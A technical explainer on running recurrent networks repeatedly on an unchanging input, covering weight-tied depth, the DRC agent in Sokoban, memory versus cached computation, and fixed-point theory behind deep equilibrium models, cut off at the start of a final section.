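# Running a Recurrent Network on an Unchanging Input: Shared-Weight Depth, Iterative Refinement and Convergence

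## What it means to run a recurrent network on an unchanging input

A recurrent neural network keeps a state, which is a list of numbers, and updates it by repeatedly applying one function to the current state and an input. Most recurrent networks process sequences such as speech or text. Each update takes in a new piece of the sequence, and the state carries forward relevant information from the earlier pieces. The input can also stay the same, in which case the network updates its state several times on the same data before it gives an output.

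An agent that plays a puzzle game might receive the whole board, update its state three times and then make a move. The board does not change during these updates, so the agent receives no new information, and within them its state has no earlier observation to preserve. If the extra updates help, it is because the agent uses them to work something out from the board, for instance that a push which looks good now will leave a box stuck five moves later.

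Graves (2016), in *Adaptive Computation Time for Recurrent Neural Networks*, separated this use of recurrence from memory with a task that had no earlier inputs to remember. Each example was a single vector of 64 numbers, and a small network had to report whether the vector contained an odd or an even number of ones. With one update per vector, the average error was almost 40%, against 50% for guessing. When the network could update its state repeatedly on the same vector, and the training objective penalized the extra time lightly enough, the average error fell below 5%. The comparison does not perfectly isolate the effect of added computation, because repeated updates also let the network use its recurrent weights, which a single update leaves unused.

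### Terms

A *tick* is one application of the update function. An *environment step* is one cycle of observing and acting, and it may contain several ticks. The puzzle agent runs three ticks per step. The *carried state* is the hidden activations that the network passes from one environment step to the next.

A recurrent network uses the same parameters at every tick. *Deep Equilibrium Models* (Bai, Kolter and Koltun, 2019) uses the term *weight tying* for applying the same transformation at every layer of a deep network. The term also fits recurrent networks, because they can be *unrolled* into a stack of layers, with one copy of the update per tick. Three ticks on one input are then equivalent to a three-layer feedforward network whose layers share their weights.

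*Effective depth* is the number of layers a network applies in sequence, counting repeats, and it can far exceed the number of layers the network stores. *LoopCD* (2026) gives the count for a transformer (the design behind most current language models) with a loop in the middle. If the network has p layers before the loop, k inside it and l after it, and the loop runs d times, it stores p + k + l layers and applies p + kd + l. The language model Huginn-0125 has 2 layers before its loop, 4 inside and 2 after, so with 32 passes it stores 8 layers and applies 132.

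Quite different loops can have the same depth. *Towards Looped Models Done Right* (Huang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) compared two designs that each store 28 layers and apply 112. One, in the style of the Ouro model family, runs all 28 layers four times. The other, in the style of the Huginn family, runs 8 layers once, then a middle block of 12 layers eight times, then another 8 layers once.

A loop can also overwrite its own input. If the input enters only at the first tick, later ticks have to rely on whatever remains of it in the state. *Input injection*, which some papers call recall, avoids this by feeding the original input in again at every tick. Huang and colleagues trained language models of 730 million parameters with and without it. In the models with a middle loop, injection raised the score on BBH-CoT, a set of reasoning tasks with worked examples in the prompt, from 48.3 to 54.9,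 but lowered the score on the mathematics test MATH500 from 32.8 to 29.2. Injection seems to help most where the answer depends on material in the prompt.

### Sokoban and the DRC agent

Much of the evidence about ticks in agents comes from Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player walks around a walled grid and pushes boxes onto target squares. Walking into a box pushes it one square forward if the square behind it is free. The player cannot pull boxes, so some mistakes are irreversible. For example, a box in a corner stays there, and if the corner is not a target and every box is needed, the puzzle becomes unsolvable. The whole board is visible throughout. Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, add that the game is deterministic and PSPACE-complete, which places it among the hardest problems that a computer can solve with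 memory polynomial in the size of the puzzle.

The rules make Sokoban a good place to separate computation from memory. The best move depends on the board as it stands, whatever route the player took to get there, so a player with unlimited time to think before each move would have no use for a memory of earlier boards. (Researchers usually cap an episode at a fixed number of steps, and the board does not display how many remain. That is a small exception.)

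Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019), in *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*, trained agents on this game by reinforcement learning (trial and error with rewards). An agent earned 10 points for finishing a level and 1 point for each box it pushed onto a target. It lost 1 point for each box it pushed off a target and 0.01 points for every step. The agents had no explicit model of the game's rules and no built-in search procedure.

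Their network is the Deep Repeated ConvLSTM (DRC). An LSTM is a recurrent unit with gates that control how much of its state to keep and how much to overwrite. A ConvLSTM arranges that state as a grid and computes each position from a small neighbourhood, so in Sokoban a position in the state can correspond to a square of the board. A DRC(D,N) stacks D ConvLSTM modules, each with its own weights, and runs the whole stack N times per environment step, reusing the same weights each time.

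At each environment step, convolutional layers first encode the observation. The stack then updates the state. For N = 3 the rule is:

new state = f(f(f(old state, input), input), input)

or, writing s for the state, i for the encoded input and t for the environment step:

sₜ = f(f(f(sₜ₋₁, iₜ), iₜ), iₜ)

Here f is one pass through all D modules. The innermost f runs first, on the state left over from the previous environment step, and each later pass starts from the result of the one before. All three passes receive the input, which is called input injection, and Guez and colleagues supply it to every module in the stack. After the third pass, the network combines the top module's output with the encoded input to compute a probability for each action and an estimate of the reward still to come.

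A DRC(3,3) agent therefore stores three modules and applies nine per environment step. The layout of the state suggests that one use of this repetition is to move information across the board. In the DRC(3,3) agent that Bush and colleagues study, each module reads a 3 × 3 neighbourhood, so a single application moves information by one square. Relating a box on one side of the board to a target on the other takes several applications, and extra ticks provide them without adding weights. The number of ticks does not strictly limit reach, however, because the original design also has a shortcut that computes averages and maxima over the whole grid and sends the results to every position.

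### Ticks and carried state

The formula contains two loops. The inner loop repeats the update at each tick within an environment step, and the outer loop carries the old state, sₜ₋₁, from one environment step to the next. By the end of the tenth step of an episode, a DRC(3,3) agent has run 30 ticks, but only the last three had the current board as input.

When the observation stays the same from one step to the next, the two loops become one. Under the DRC's formula, two environment steps on one observation are exactly six ticks. Researchers can therefore test the effect of extra computation with *thinking steps*, environment steps on which the agent sees the same observation again and its actions have no effect. Unlike the DRC's formula, the design that Graves used adds a flag to the input to mark the first update on each new item, which would break this equality.

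Either loop can exist without the other, as the following agents show.

| | State carried between steps | No state carried |
|---|---|---|
| **One tick per step** | DRC(1,1), a standard ConvLSTM | DRC(1,1) with its state reset at every step |
| **Several ticks per step** | DRC(3,3) | Looped Actor |

Looped Actor (Rusch, Seyde and colleagues, 2026) applies one transformer block repeatedly to the current board, stops when its action probabilities have nearly stopped changing, and starts afresh at the next step. The DRC(1,1) with a reset state has no loop within a step or across steps. It solved around 95% of the ordinary levels, so a high score on them is weak evidence about either loop. Guez and colleagues built a harder set from new levels that this network failed to solve in ten attempts.

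Each loop can also partly substitute for the other. *Temporal Recurrence Favors Fewer Layers* (Anokhin, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, 2026) varied how many layers a Sokoban agent applies within each environment step. Agents that carried a state between steps stopped improving at a depth of two to four layers, while agents without one were still improving at 16 when the compute budget was large. This is consistent with the idea that a shallow agent with a carried state continues its computation over later steps. Removing the carried state may therefore take away computing time as well as memory.

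### Where the idea comes from

Running a recurrent network on a constant input goes back at least to 1987. *Backpropagation in Perceptrons with Feedback* (Almeida, 1989) describes a method from that year for training networks with feedback connections. The input stays fixed while the units change, and the output is read once they reach a stable state. Almeida assumed that the desired outputs depend only on present inputs, so the recurrence did not need to provide memory. Pineda independently developed a closely related method in *Generalization of Back-Propagation to Recurrent Neural Networks* (1987) and tried it on the two-bit parity task, where the feedback connection brought only a modest gain in speed.

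In those networks, the dynamics determined when the computation ended. Graves instead had the network learn when to stop. After each update, a halting unit outputs a number between 0 and 1, and the updates end once these numbers add up to almost 1. *Comparing Fixed and Adaptive Computation Time for Recurrent Neural Networks* (2018) describes a simpler network that drops the halting unit and runs a fixed number of updates on every input. This is the same as repeating each item of the sequence that many times, with a flag to mark new items. The N of a DRC agent is also a fixed number of updates per input.

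*Universal Transformers* (Dehghani, Gouws and colleagues, 2018) introduced a model that recurs over depth instead of over the positions of a sequence. The model holds one vector for each symbol of a text and revises all the vectors in parallel. In each revision, attention first combines information from across the text, and then a transition function processes each vector separately. Both operations use the same weights in every revision. With a fixed number of revisions, the model is equivalent to a multi-layer transformer with tied weights across layers.

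One version of the Universal Transformer adds the halting mechanism from Graves to each position, so that some symbols stop early and their vectors pass forward unchanged while others continue. On bAbI, a set of questions about short stories, this version averaged 2.3 revisions per position for questions that required one supporting fact and 3.8 for those that required three, with a wide spread around the higher figure. Unlike the DRC, the Universal Transformer adds a code for the number of the current revision to every vector. Its ticks therefore share their weights but are not quite the same function, which matters when discussing whether the network settles.

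Bai and colleagues observed that weight-tied networks tend to approach a fixed point, a state that the update leaves unchanged, as the update is repeated. They built *deep equilibrium models*, which find that state with a numerical solver and read the output from it. They placed the idea in the tradition of Almeida and Pineda's recurrent backpropagation and applied it to large language-modelling tasks, whereas the earlier work had been small in scale.

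Most recent networks of this kind are *looped transformers*, which apply the same block of layers repeatedly before giving an output. Geiping, McLeish and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning*, trained a language model that can do extra computation on its hidden state without writing out its reasoning. *Looped Reasoning Finishes Earlier Than You Think* (2026) distinguishes such general models from small puzzle solvers and from models organised around an equilibrium. One of the puzzle solvers refines a hidden state and a draft answer together, and some of the equilibrium models stop when their state has nearly stopped changing.

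### Two open questions

Halting a model when its state stops changing assumes that a settled state means the computation is finished. Daulbaev, Glazkov and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning on the Simplex*, found exceptions in both directions on Sudoku. One looped model solved 89% of 1,000 puzzles although the states at which it halted were not fixed points. Another model settled into stable but incorrect grids on a few puzzles.

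A recurrent architecture does not by itself show that an agent remembers. The DRC's update rule includes the old state, which could hold a record of boards the agent no longer sees. It could also hold *cached computation*, meaning results from earlier steps that the agent could work out again from the current board. Or the old state might not affect the agent's choices, in which case the agent follows a *memoryless policy*, a rule that chooses actions based only on the current observation. The update rule is the same in all three cases, so distinguishing them requires experiments on trained agents.

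## Theory: why repeated updates equal a deep network, and what follows about memory

A recurrent network that always starts from the same state, s₀, and receives an unchanging input x has state s₁ = f(s₀, x) after one tick, s₂ = f(s₁, x) after two, and so on up to tick K. In a feedforward network, each layer likewise works on the result of the layer before it. If layer k computes sₖ = f(sₖ₋₁, x), it performs the same arithmetic as tick k and produces the same numbers. K ticks are therefore exactly a K-layer feedforward network with equal weights in every layer, for any function f.

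The proof assumes that the starting state s₀ is constant. A constant s₀ is part of the network, like a bias, and Bai and colleagues set it to zero. If s₀ is left over from earlier computation, it is a second input to the unrolled network, and the output may depend on it as well as on x. The unrolled network also needs input injection, which feeds x directly to every layer.

### From separate weights to one shared update

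Ordinary deep networks have different weights in each layer, which makes weight tying look like a severe restriction. Bai and colleagues proved that it does not limit which functions a network can compute, provided that the state may grow. Their construction gives the state one slot for each layer of the original network. At every tick, all the slots change at once. Slot 1 applies the first layer's weights to the input, slot 2 applies the second layer's weights to the old contents of slot 1, and so on down the line. For a three-layer network with weight matrices W₁, W₂ and W₃, biases b₁, b₂ and b₃, and a nonlinearity σ, the update is:

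new h₁ = σ(W₁x + b₁)

new h₂ = σ(W₂h₁ + b₂)

new h₃ = σ(W₃h₂ + b₃)

This is the same function of the state (h₁, h₂, h₃) and the input x at every tick. In matrix form, one large matrix multiplies the state. It has W₂ and W₃ just below its diagonal and zeros everywhere else, so each multiplication shifts results one slot along. The original layers can have different nonlinearities, because each slot can keep its own.

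A network with two layers of one unit each shows the mechanism in numbers. Let h₁ = relu(2x) and h₂ = relu(3h₁ − 1), where relu leaves positive numbers alone and turns negative ones into zero. For x = 1, the feedforward network computes h₁ = 2 and then h₂ = 5. The tied version updates both values together, starting from (0, 0):

| | h₁ | h₂ | Distance from previous state |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Start** | 0 | 0 | – |
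| **Tick 1** | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| **Tick 2** | 2 | 5 | 5 |
| **Tick 3** | 2 | 5 | 0 |

At tick 1, the second slot uses the old h₁, which is 0, so it computes relu(−1) = 0. At tick 2, it uses the correct h₁ and computes 5, and nothing changes after that.

The same happens with any number of layers. Slot 1 depends only on the input, so it is correct after one tick and stays correct. Slot 2 depends only on slot 1, so it is correct from tick 2 onwards. After L ticks, all L slots hold the values that the feedforward network would compute. Further ticks leave them unchanged, so the state has reached a fixed point. The starting values don't affect this final state. From (7, 9), the example goes to (2, 20) and then to (2, 5).

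Any feedforward network written in this way therefore settles after at most L ticks. Even a network with random weights does so, though its answer is useless, so settling in this construction shows only that a fixed-length computation has finished.

The state also does not have to approach its final value gradually. In the example, the distance between successive states (the *step change*) rises from 2 to 5 before it falls to 0. The 0 in the second slot after tick 1 does not approximate the 5 that follows. Reading the output one tick early would give nothing useful, whereas a network that refines an answer should have a passable one by then.

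Bai and colleagues also joined states together to show that one deep equilibrium model can compute the same function as two in series. The combined state holds both fixed points, and the second part of the update takes the first part of the state as input. Stacking these models therefore doesn't increase the range of functions they can represent, whereas ordinary networks usually gain that range through depth.

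### What the equivalence leaves out

The construction preserves the function and the number of sequential steps, but it requires more computation and can require more weights. A network with 100 inputs and ten layers of 100 units has 100,000 weights, leaving out biases. The tied version has a state of 1,000 units, and it still has 100,000 weights if all the zeros in its large matrix stay zero. Bai and colleagues used dense matrices in their models, though, and a dense matrix for a state of 1,000 units has a million entries. The tied version also updates all ten slots at each of ten ticks, so it performs 100 layer computations, while the original network performs ten.

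Weight tying saves parameters when the state stays small. A tied layer with 100 units needs 10,000 weights for its state and another 10,000 for its input, however many ticks it runs. The theorem does not guarantee that a network of this size can compute the same function as ten separate layers.

The two designs also train differently. Unrolling a recurrent network into K layers and storing each layer's weights separately gives K equal copies of the weights. Copies near the output generally receive different corrections from copies near the input, so the copies differ after one training step. The recurrent network adds up the corrections for all its ticks and applies the sum to its single set of weights. Experiments are needed to determine which design learns better.

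The equivalence also needs a limit on the number of ticks, because no finite stack of layers can cover runs of unlimited length. If a network controls when it stops, we can unroll it up to the longest run its designers allow. *Consciousness* (2014), an essay on the theory that identifies consciousness with integrated information, includes this condition when it describes how a feedforward network can approximate a network with feedback. It adds that the feedforward version will generally need many more units and connections.

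Two networks that behave identically can work differently inside. *Same behavior, different mechanism* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) constructs a recurrent network of four noisy units and a feedforward chain that, after two updates, have the same output probabilities for every input. An experimenter who only sets the input and reads the output at that delay cannot tell which network is which, however many trials there are. Recording one internal unit gives odds of 20 to 1 in favour of the right answer after about 17 trials, and recording all four units gives the same odds after about four trials. The paper also proves that for any chosen number of updates, every recurrent network has a feedforward counterpart that matches its output probabilities.

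Networks with the same architecture and behaviour can still differ internally. In one study, He and colleagues trained 30 recurrent networks to report whether the number of ones so far in a sequence was odd or even, and all 30 reached 100% accuracy. They then looked for the smallest group of hidden units that carried the answer. This group had two units in ten networks, three in nineteen and four in one.

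In *The Unfolding Argument*, Doerig, Schurger and colleagues (2019) used the equivalence to argue against theories that identify consciousness with recurrent wiring. They argued that if a feedforward network can give all the same responses as a recurrent one, no behavioural experiment can support such a theory. The main reply is that experimenters may also use measurements of brain activity, which can distinguish systems that behave alike.

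### When the input changes

Everything so far concerned one unchanging input. For an agent whose observations change, unrolling gives a network with several inputs. For a DRC(3,3) agent at its second environment step, the state is:

s₂ = f(f(f(s₁, i₂), i₂), i₂), where s₁ = f(f(f(s₀, i₁), i₁), i₁)

Written as a stack, this is six passes through the modules. The first board, i₁, enters the first three passes, and the second board, i₂, enters the last three. Unrolling removes the loop from the diagram, but the stack's output can still depend on i₁, which the agent no longer sees.

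Memory without a recurrent loop is common in practice. A transformer can take a long series of past observations as input and look up the one it needs. Ni, Eysenbach and colleagues (2023) found in *When Do Transformers Shine in RL?* that transformer agents could solve a task that required an observation from 1,500 steps earlier.

A recurrent network can also lack memory. Suppose that a DRC agent returns to the constant state s₀ at the start of every environment step. The state after its ticks is then a function of s₀ and the current observation, and since s₀ never varies, it is a function of the current observation alone. So are the action probabilities that the network computes from it. The agent follows a memoryless policy whatever its wiring and however many ticks it runs. (This assumes that nothing else brings in the past. Some agents receive their previous action or several recent frames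 as part of the observation.)

### A behavioural test for memory

An agent's wiring does not show whether it has memory, so it makes sense to define memory by behaviour. An agent has memory in this sense if, given the same present observation, it behaves differently depending on what came before. In Sokoban, one could test this by bringing an agent to the same board by two routes, with the player on the same square, and comparing the probabilities it gives to the four moves. The comparison should use probabilities because an agent that samples its moves from them may move differently even without memory.

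Ni and colleagues made this idea precise by defining the *policy memory length* as the smallest number n for which the action probabilities depend only on the last n observations and the actions between them. A memoryless policy has a memory length of at most 1. They distinguish this from the *context length*, which is how much history the policy takes as input. A recurrent policy has an unlimited context length because its state could in principle carry information from any earlier step, but its memory length may still be 1.

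Guez and colleagues wrote the DRC's policy as a function of the whole history of observations, which describes its context length, not its memory length. *Unraveling the Complexity of Memory in RL Agents* (Cherepanov, Kachaev and colleagues, 2024) warns that researchers use "memory" to mean many different things and have misjudged agents' abilities as a result.

The memory length of a policy can be much shorter than the task seems to require. In a task called Repeat First, the agent earns rewards by repeating, at every step, the first thing it observed. That observation may be hundreds of steps old, but Ni and colleagues put the memory length of the best policy at 2, because an agent that answered correctly last time can copy its last answer. The agent's last action already contains the information, so its internal state doesn't have to preserve it over the whole episode.

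In this test, a single pair of histories that leads to different action probabilities proves that the past matters, but matching probabilities on even a thousand pairs do not prove that it never does, because the agent may have a memory that affects only rare situations.

### Remembered information and cached computation

A carried state can change behaviour for two different reasons. First, it may hold information the agent can no longer see. In a T-maze, a sign at the start of a corridor shows which way to turn at the far end. Once the agent has passed the sign, no amount of computation on its current view will recover the right direction.

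The state may instead hold cached computation. Suppose a Sokoban agent works out at step 3 which box should go to which target. If it lost this result at step 4, it would only need extra ticks to work it out again.

The behavioural test detects both. Suppose two copies of a DRC(3,3) agent face the same board. One has played 20 environment steps and has run 60 ticks, most of them on boards that closely resemble this one. The other has just started and has run three ticks. If they give different probabilities to the four moves, their behaviour depends on the past, but the reason may be only that the first copy has done more computation on similar boards.

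One can separate the two cases by asking whether extra ticks on the present observation could replace the past. An agent whose state has been erased should catch up, given enough ticks, if it lost only cached computation, but it cannot if it lost information about something out of sight. Recovery is therefore more informative than failure in such experiments, because an agent that fails to recover may have lost irreplaceable information or may never have learned to start from a blank state in the middle of a puzzle.

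Some contents of a state fit neither description neatly. A puzzle may have two equally short solutions, and an agent may choose one early and stick to it. The agent could find a good solution again from the board alone, but it might not be able to tell which one it had chosen. Erasing the choice could then change the agent's moves without changing its score, which is a reason to measure both.

### What full observability implies

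A Sokoban player with unlimited time to think needs no memory. This is one case of a theorem about *Markov decision processes* (MDPs), in which the reward and the probabilities of the next state depend only on the current state and the action. If the agent can observe the full state, some memoryless policy, which looks only at the current state, is optimal even among policies that use the whole history. Jamieson stresses this point in slides for a university course on reinforcement learning.

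The lecture notes *The Fundamental Theorem* prove this for MDPs with finitely many states and actions. Let v\*(s) be the highest expected total reward that any policy can achieve from state s, where each step into the future multiplies a reward by a discount factor γ below 1. These values satisfy the equation

v\*(s) = maxₐ [ r(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) v\*(s′) ]

where r(s, a) is the immediate reward for action a, P(s′ | s, a) is the probability that s′ comes next, and the sum runs over all possible next states. An agent that always takes an action with the highest value in the brackets achieves v\*(s) from every state. Nothing in the brackets refers to how the agent reached s, so this policy is memoryless.

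No policy that uses history can beat every memoryless policy, and the notes prove this by counting visits. For any policy and starting point, the proof adds up how often the agent takes each action in each state, with later visits discounted by γ. The expected total reward depends only on these counts. A memoryless policy can reproduce them exactly by choosing each action in a state with probability equal to that action's share of the state's discounted count.

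For example, suppose an agent stands at a junction where both turnings lead straight back to the junction. It alternates between left and right, starting with left, so it must remember its last turn. With γ = 0.9, the discounted count of left turns is 1 + 0.81 + 0.6561 + … ≈ 5.26, and the count of right turns is 0.9 times that, about 4.74. An agent with no memory that turns left with probability 0.526 has the same expected counts, and so the same expected reward.

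Ni and colleagues reach the same conclusion with a different argument. They prove that an optimal policy never needs a longer history than the task's rewards and transitions depend on. In an MDP, both depend on at most one observation.

The theorem places no limit on computation, so it covers every function from states to actions, including those that would take a network millions of ticks to compute. A real agent has a few ticks per environment step, which may be too few to find the best move on a difficult board. If carrying a state between steps helps such an agent in a fully observed MDP, the natural explanation is that the carried state provides results the agent had no time to compute in the current step.

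The Sokoban experiments in *Temporal Recurrence Favors Fewer Layers* fit this explanation. Agents with a carried state scored higher than agents without one at all three compute budgets. With the smallest budget, the best agent with a carried state applied four layers per environment step and outscored the best agent without one, which applied eight. Because the ConvLSTM's gates might help agents with a carried state and be useless to the others, a further experiment used simpler convolutional layers, so that the two kinds of agent differed only in one extra connection from the previous step. Agents with a carried state again stopped benefiting from extra layers at a shallower depth than agents without one.

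Limited computation is still not the only possible explanation, because each agent was trained separately and carrying a state may make a good policy easier to learn, even if the finished policy could do without it. The benefit should also depend on the task since, as the same paper points out, a state can save computation only if successive steps belong to the same problem. An agent walking down a corridor can keep improving its plan, but its earlier computation would be useless if each step brought an unrelated puzzle.

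The theorem also does not show that a trained agent has no memory. An agent might still retain information about earlier boards and respond to it, because training never removed that behavior.

### The exception of a hidden clock

If an episode has a time limit that the agent can't see, the visible board doesn't show the full state. *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning* (Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues, 2017) illustrates the problem with a two-state game. The agent starts in state A, where it can stay for no reward or jump to state B for a reward of 1. It cannot leave state B, and it loses 1 point at every later step. If the game lasts ten steps, an agent that jumps at the last step scores 1, and one that jumps at the first step scores 1 − 9 = −8.

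State A looks the same at every step, so an agent without memory cannot tell the last step from the first. Its best option is to stay put and score 0. With a carried state, the agent can count the steps and jump at the right moment. It has to remember the count because it cannot compute it from the current observation. Pardo and colleagues note that counting from the start of the episode is enough if the time limit never varies.

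Researchers can remove the exception by showing the agent how much time remains. Pardo and colleagues did this on a set of simulated control tasks, and the agents performed significantly better. One agent, a hopping robot, learned to gain a little extra distance by throwing itself forward as time ran out.

In Sokoban, a hidden clock should matter mostly near the end of an episode, when an agent might give up on a distant box to make sure it places a nearer one. If a carried state already improves the agent's choices in the first few moves, a clock probably isn't the reason.

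## Theory: when repeated updates settle, and what settling erases

A network whose state is a single number already shows most of what can happen when an update repeats on one input. Let the update be

s′ = 0.5s + x

where s is the old state, s′ is the new state and x is the input. With x = 3 and a starting state of 0, the state moves to 3, 4.5, 5.25 and 5.625, approaching 6. From a start of 10 it moves to 8, 7, 6.5 and 6.25, approaching the same value. Since 0.5 × 6 + 3 = 6, the update leaves 6 unchanged, so 6 is a fixed point for this input. For a general input, the fixed point is 2x.

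Some fixed points repel nearby states. The update s′ = 2s − 6 also leaves 6 unchanged, but a start at 7 leads to 8, 10 and 14. An *attractor* is a fixed point, or some other set of states, that nearby states approach under repeated updates. Another kind of attractor is a *limit cycle*, a repeating sequence of states. The update s′ = −tanh(2s), where tanh squeezes every number into the range from −1 to 1, leaves 0 unchanged, but a start at 0.1 leads to wider and wider swings around 0 until the state alternates between about 0.96 and −0.96.

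The step change is zero exactly when the state is a fixed point. In the first example it halves at every tick (3, 1.5, 0.75), while in the limit cycle it stays at about 1.9.

### Contraction

In the first example, subtracting 2x from both sides gives s′ − 2x = 0.5(s − 2x), so every tick halves the distance to the fixed point. More generally, an update is a *contraction* if some number c below 1 satisfies

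‖f(s, x) − f(r, x)‖ ≤ c ‖s − r‖

for every pair of states s and r, where the double bars denote distance. Banach proved in 1922 that a contraction has exactly one fixed point, s\*, and that repeated updates approach it from every starting state at a guaranteed rate:

‖sₖ − s\*‖ ≤ cᵏ ‖s₀ − s\*‖

The state must converge because each step change is at most c times the one before, so all future step changes add up to a finite distance. There can't be two fixed points, because a tick would have to leave both where they are while bringing them closer together.

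By the same sum, if the latest update changed the state by d, the state is now within d × c/(1 − c) of the fixed point. This bound is d for c = 0.5 and 999d for c = 0.999, so a step change of 0.001 guarantees an error of at most 0.001 in the first case and at most about 1 in the second. A program that halts on small step changes relies on c being well below 1, and for a trained network we usually don't know c.

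If no such c exists, the step change can shrink toward zero even though the state never settles. For example, the update s′ = s + e⁻ˢ, started at 0, has a step change of about one millionth after a million ticks, but the state has reached about 13.8 and will keep growing without limit.

### Stability near one fixed point

Contraction must hold for every pair of states, and a trained network may not satisfy it. A weaker test covers only states near one fixed point. It uses the Jacobian J at that point, the matrix whose entries give the rate at which each number in the new state changes with each number in the old one. If the state differs from the fixed point by a small displacement d, the displacement after the next tick is approximately Jd.

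Whether displacements die out depends on the eigenvalues of J, the factors by which it scales vectors in certain directions. If all of them are smaller than 1 in size, states that start close enough converge to the fixed point. If any is larger than 1 in size, some small displacements grow. If the largest has size exactly 1, the test is inconclusive.

The eigenvalues of J describe the long run, but a displacement can grow over the first few ticks before it shrinks. Suppose J has the rows (0.5, 10) and (0, 0.5), so both eigenvalues are 0.5. A displacement of (0, 1) becomes (10, 0.5), then (10, 0.25), then (7.5, 0.125), and doesn't shrink to about 0.2 until the tenth tick. To rule out such growth, a network has to meet a stricter condition, which *Path Independent Equilibrium Models Can Better Exploit Test-Time Computation* (Anil, Pokle and colleagues, 2022) states in terms of singular values.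 The largest singular value is the most that J stretches a displacement in any direction. If it stays below a fixed bound smaller than 1 at every state, the update is a contraction.

*Damping* can stabilise a fixed point without moving it. A damped update goes only a fraction β of the way to the new state:

s′ = (1 − β)s + β f(s, x)

Damping turns each eigenvalue λ into 1 − β + βλ. In a Sudoku example from Daulbaev and colleagues, the dominant eigenvalues near the point where a looped model halted were the complex pair −0.13 ± 1.03i, with magnitude about 1.04. Any β below 0.966 would have made displacements in those directions shrink, but the model's own damping rule had only lowered β to about 0.99, so they were still growing when the model stopped.

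### Deep equilibrium models

Papers on deep equilibrium models usually write z for the state, so the fixed point that such a model looks for satisfies

z = f(z, x)

where f may be a whole transformer layer. The model treats this equation as a root-finding problem. It defines the mismatch g(z) = f(z, x) − z, starts from a guess such as z = 0, and adjusts z until g is nearly zero or a limit on the number of attempts runs out.

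Newton's method, a standard root-finder, uses the slope of g to predict where g reaches zero. For f(z, x) = 0.5z + x with x = 3, g is 3 at z = 0 and its slope is −0.5, so the method predicts z = 6. This is exactly right because g is a straight line. When g is curved, the method takes several such steps. Computing all the slopes takes too much computation for a large network, so Bai and colleagues used Broyden's method, which estimates them from how g changed in earlier steps.

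A root-finder can also reach fixed points that repeated updates would miss. The update z′ = −2z + 3 has a fixed point at 1, but from 0 it goes to 3, −3, 9 and −15. Newton's method finds 1 in a single step. Bai, Koltun and Kolter (2021) note in *Stabilizing Equilibrium Models by Jacobian Regularization* that a fixed point may exist, and a strong solver may find it, where plain iteration oscillates or diverges. In the original 2019 experiments, a weight-tied transformer run layer by layer tended to oscillate around its fixed point later in training, whereas the solver converged. A deep equilibrium model can therefore output a state that the same network would never settle into through repeated updates.

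Training needs the effect of each weight on the fixed point. Let θ be a weight. Changing θ changes z\* in two ways, directly through f and indirectly because z\* is also an input to f:

dz\*/dθ = J (dz\*/dθ) + ∂f/∂θ

Solving for dz\*/dθ and multiplying by the effect of z\* on the loss ℓ (the training error) gives the gradient:

∂ℓ/∂θ = (∂ℓ/∂z\*) (I − J)⁻¹ (∂f/∂θ)

Here I is the identity matrix and J is the Jacobian at the fixed point. This method, *implicit differentiation*, does not depend on how the solver reached z\*.

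The formula is easy to check on z = θz + x, whose fixed point is x/(1 − θ). With θ = 0.5 and x = 3, the fixed point is 6. The direct effect ∂f/∂θ equals z\*, which is 6, and multiplying it by (1 − 0.5)⁻¹ = 2 gives a total effect of 12. Differentiating x/(1 − θ) directly gives the same number, x/(1 − θ)² = 12. The total is also a sum over ticks, where changing the weight at the last tick contributes 6, changing it one tick earlier contributes 3, then 1.5, and so on. When repeated updates converge, implicit differentiation gives the total that unrolling would reach over infinitely many ticks.

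Nobody computes the inverse matrix for a large network. The row vector u = (∂ℓ/∂z\*)(I − J)⁻¹ satisfies another fixed-point equation, u = uJ + ∂ℓ/∂z\*, so a second run of the solver finds u. Anil and colleagues cite later work that replaced the inverse with the identity matrix without reducing final performance.

Ordinary training of an unrolled network stores the state at every tick, so its memory use grows with the number of ticks. A deep equilibrium model stores only the final state and the input, however many steps the solver took. Bai and colleagues compared a 70-layer network called TrellisNet with an equilibrium version of the same size on the language-modelling dataset WikiText-103. The equilibrium version used 3.3 gigabytes of training memory instead of 24.7 and had about the same prediction error, but it took 2.4 times as long to train and 1.64 times as long to run.

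Training also tends to make the fixed point harder to find. The solver may need more than three times as many steps at the end of training as at the start. Bai, Koltun and Kolter (2021) connected this with a growing Jacobian and added a penalty on its size to the training objective. An equilibrium transformer then needed 12 evaluations of its layer instead of 30, while its perplexity, a measure of prediction error, rose from 24.0 to 24.9. Stopping the unpenalised model after 12 evaluations gave a perplexity of 29.2.

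The penalty can't make up for a layer that moves information too slowly. If each evaluation covers only a 5 × 5 neighbourhood of a 1024 × 1024 image, six evaluations cannot take distant parts of the image into account. According to the paper, forcing the state to settle that quickly is possible but would reduce accuracy.

### Guaranteeing that a fixed point exists

The equation z = f(z, x) may have no solution, or more than one. The update z′ = relu(2z + 1) has no fixed point, because its result is always larger than z. The update z′ = relu(2z − 1) has two, at 0 and 1.

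Winston and Kolter (2020), in *Monotone operator equilibrium networks*, found a condition on the weights that guarantees exactly one. Their network has the form

z = σ(Wz + Ux + b)

where W and U are weight matrices, b is a bias and σ is a common nonlinearity such as relu or tanh. The condition is that for some positive number m, every vector v satisfies

vᵀ(I − W)v ≥ m‖v‖²

For a single unit, this means that W is at most 1 − m. The condition rules out large positive feedback, and therefore both examples above, but allows negative feedback of any strength.

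Training would normally push W out of this region. Winston and Kolter therefore train two unrestricted matrices, A and B, and build W from them:

W = (1 − m)I − AᵀA + B − Bᵀ

The condition then holds automatically, because the B terms cancel in vᵀ(I − W)v. This leaves m‖v‖² + ‖Av‖², which is at least m‖v‖².

Even with this guarantee, plain iteration can fail to converge. The update z′ = relu(−3z + 4) meets the condition and has its only fixed point at 1, yet from 0 it alternates between 4 and 0 forever. Damping inside the relu fixes this. With β = 0.25, the update becomes relu(0.75z + 0.25(−3z + 4)), which equals 1 for every z. Winston and Kolter prove that such damped updates converge if β is small enough, and they also use a faster solver that converges for any positive step size.

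Another approach is to confine the state to a bounded region without holes or dents, for instance by making it a set of probabilities. Brouwer's theorem then guarantees that any continuous update that keeps the state inside the region has a fixed point, whatever the weights. The theorem doesn't rule out several fixed points or ensure that iteration reaches one. Daulbaev and colleagues built a Sudoku solver on this principle and rely on training to make the updates reach the correct solution.

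### How much a settling network can compute

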